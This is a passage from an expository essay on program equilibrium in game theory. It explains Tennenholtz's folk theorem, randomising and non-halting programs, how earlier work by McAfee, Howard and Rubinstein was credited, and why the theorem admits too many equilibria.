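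To prove the second theorem, Tennenholtz has all the players submit the same program. It lists an agreed action for each player, and each player's part in punishing each of the others. Each copy gets its own player's number from the term MYINDEX, which does the same job as the label in the pair of machines above. It then checks the other players' programs in order and plays its part in punishing the first player whose program differs from its own. If none differs, it plays its agreed action. A player who deviates alone gets at most their minimax payoff, so nobody gains by deviating.

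The printed proof stops there, although the theorem also says that no other payoffs are possible. This second half depends on the programming language being simple. A program can compare the submitted texts with one another, but not with a stored text. A player can therefore add a harmless instruction that makes their program different from everyone else's, and the other programs will respond in the same way to every such text. The player can then choose the best reply to that response, which earns at least the minimax payoff. The contrarian is not a counterexample, because programs in this language cannot run each other.

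### Randomising programs

A program in Tennenholtz's language outputs a probability for each action, and the action is then drawn according to these probabilities. In the prisoner's dilemma, DO(1, 0) means always cooperating and DO(0, 1) means always defecting.

Letting programs randomise gives matching pennies an equilibrium that Rubinstein's deterministic machines cannot reach. Randomising lowers each player's minimax payoff from 1 to 0, so two programs that show each side half the time are in equilibrium. Reading the opponent's text reveals the probabilities but not which side the opponent will show.

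Programs can also enforce an agreement about probabilities. Suppose two players have agreed to cooperate half the time. In a repeated game, a player who cooperated only 40% of the time might go unnoticed for many rounds. In a one-shot game between programs, the player would have to change a number in the program, and the other program would detect this before play began. Tennenholtz adds that a real computer can store probabilities only to a limited precision.

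However, the programs randomise separately, which rules out some attractive compromises. In the Battle of the Sexes, a shared coin toss between (*a*, *a*) and (*b*, *b*) would give each player 1.5 on average. With separate draws, the highest equal payoff is 0.75 each, which they get when each plays *a* with probability one half. Tennenholtz leaves mixtures of programs for further study, and Cooper and colleagues add the words "without correlation" when they restate his theorem.

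### Programs that do not stop

Tennenholtz avoids the halting problem because his language has no loops. Each program follows its instructions once, from top to bottom, until it reaches an action. A player who submits an invalid program gets a very low payoff and the others get a high one, so nobody has a reason to submit one.

For other languages, he proposes requiring that a program always reach an action, whatever programs the other players submit. He calls this straightforward, and the requirement is easy to write into the definition of the game, but in a richer language no machine could check that every submitted program meets it.

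The four versions compare as follows:

| | What a program receives | Games covered | General theorem | Programs that may not stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **McAfee (1984)** | Opponent's text | Prisoner's dilemma | None that later papers report | His own program always stops |
| **Howard (1988)** | Opponent's text | Prisoner's dilemma | None | A limit on time or steps, or a rule that every program must stop |
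| **Rubinstein (1998)** | Opponent's text | Any finite two-player game | Every enforceable outcome is an equilibrium outcome; proof left as an exercise | The player gets a default action |
| **Tennenholtz (2004)** | All players' texts, including its own, and its player's number | Any finite game | Equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible, individually rational ones | The language has no loops |

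The main idea of the folk theorem was therefore in print six years before "Program equilibrium" appeared. Tennenholtz added the name, randomisation, larger numbers of players, a precise description of the allowed programs and a written proof.

### Whom did Tennenholtz cite?

The sixteen references in Tennenholtz's manuscript include Neyman's and Rubinstein's papers on finite automata, and Megiddo and Wigderson's on Turing machines with few states. They do not include the papers by McAfee, Howard, Binmore and Anderlini, or Rubinstein's 1998 book. Tennenholtz describes the similarity between earlier research and his own as mostly superficial.

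The manuscript mentions "Howard and Danielson" once, for their discussion of conditional moves in the prisoner's dilemma. Its reference list includes no paper by either. Instead, a footnote directs readers to the section on transparency in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the dilemma. A later version of that section gives more attention to Nigel Howard, for his hierarchy of conditional strategies, and mentions J. V. Howard only in a brief parenthesis. Tennenholtz's phrase "conditional moves" fits Nigel Howard better, but he could have meant either.

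The philosopher Peter Danielson also studied players that were programs able to read and run each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote a program that approximates the rule of cooperating if the opponent would cooperate in return. It cooperates with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors. Another of his programs, based on what he called reciprocal cooperation, does equally well against copies of itself and unconditional defectors but also exploits unconditional cooperators. Both can fail to produce a move against some opponents, because the program and its opponent may run each other forever.

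Economists working on computability knew the earlier papers. Anderlini cited Howard. Rubinstein wrote that his self-recognising machine followed Howard's, and he also referred readers to McAfee.

### How later papers assign credit

For some years, papers on the subject usually named only Tennenholtz. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a working paper on players who make their commitments depend on each other's, refers to the program equilibrium "of Tennenholtz", as does the abstract of Oesterheld's 2018 paper. Nakayama, by contrast, presented his programs that recognise their kin as a generalisation of Howard's.

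Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit the concept of program equilibrium differently in two versions of the same paper. In the conference version, they say that Tennenholtz introduced it in 2004. In the journal version, they say that Howard introduced it and Tennenholtz "further formalised" it, and they add in a footnote that what Howard actually showed was that a program can recognise itself. The footnote understates Howard's work, because he also set up the game and explained why the program should cooperate in it. But crediting him with the concept goes slightly too far, since he never stated the equilibrium condition.

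Other related work moved further from computer programs. In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem for players with conditional commitment devices, without specifying how the devices work. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes used Gödel numbers to define contracts that refer to each other. One such contract could promise cooperation if the other contract's number matched its own, which resembles both Binmore's exchange of numbers and Howard's program.

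Cooper and colleagues, including Oesterheld, cite McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz for the idea of players submitting programs. They credit Tennenholtz with the folk theorem and point to Rubinstein's section for comparison. This is the most accurate of these accounts because it gives sources for the game and the theorem separately and mentions Rubinstein for both.

### Too many equilibria

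The folk theorem shows how much players can achieve by reading each other's programs, but it gives little idea of what they will do. Suppose Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q* in Howard's prisoner's dilemma. Row averages 1 − *p* + 2*q* and Column averages 1 − *q* + 2*p*. Both get at least 1 whenever neither probability is more than twice the other. Half of all possible pairs of probabilities meet this condition, including these:

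| Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 2 | 2 |
| Never | Never | 1 | 1 |
| Always | Half the time | 1 | 2.5 |
| 40% of the time | 60% of the time | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The theorem therefore cannot be used to predict whether the players will cooperate, or how they will divide the gains if they do. Folk theorems for repeated games have the same weakness, and theorists tried to narrow the range of equilibria in those games with a penalty for each state in a machine, or with natural selection. Neither Rubinstein nor Tennenholtz proposes a way to choose among the equilibria of the code-reading game.

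The players themselves face this problem when they choose their programs. In the asymmetric game above, player 1 prefers *a*, *a*, which gives player 1 2 and player 2 1, while player 2 prefers *b*, *b*, which reverses those payoffs. Suppose each submits a machine designed for their preferred outcome. Neither machine recognises the other, so player 1's machine plays *a*, player 2's machine plays *b*, and both players get 0. In the ordinary game, they could rule out player 2's dominated move and settle on *a*, *a* without reading any code.
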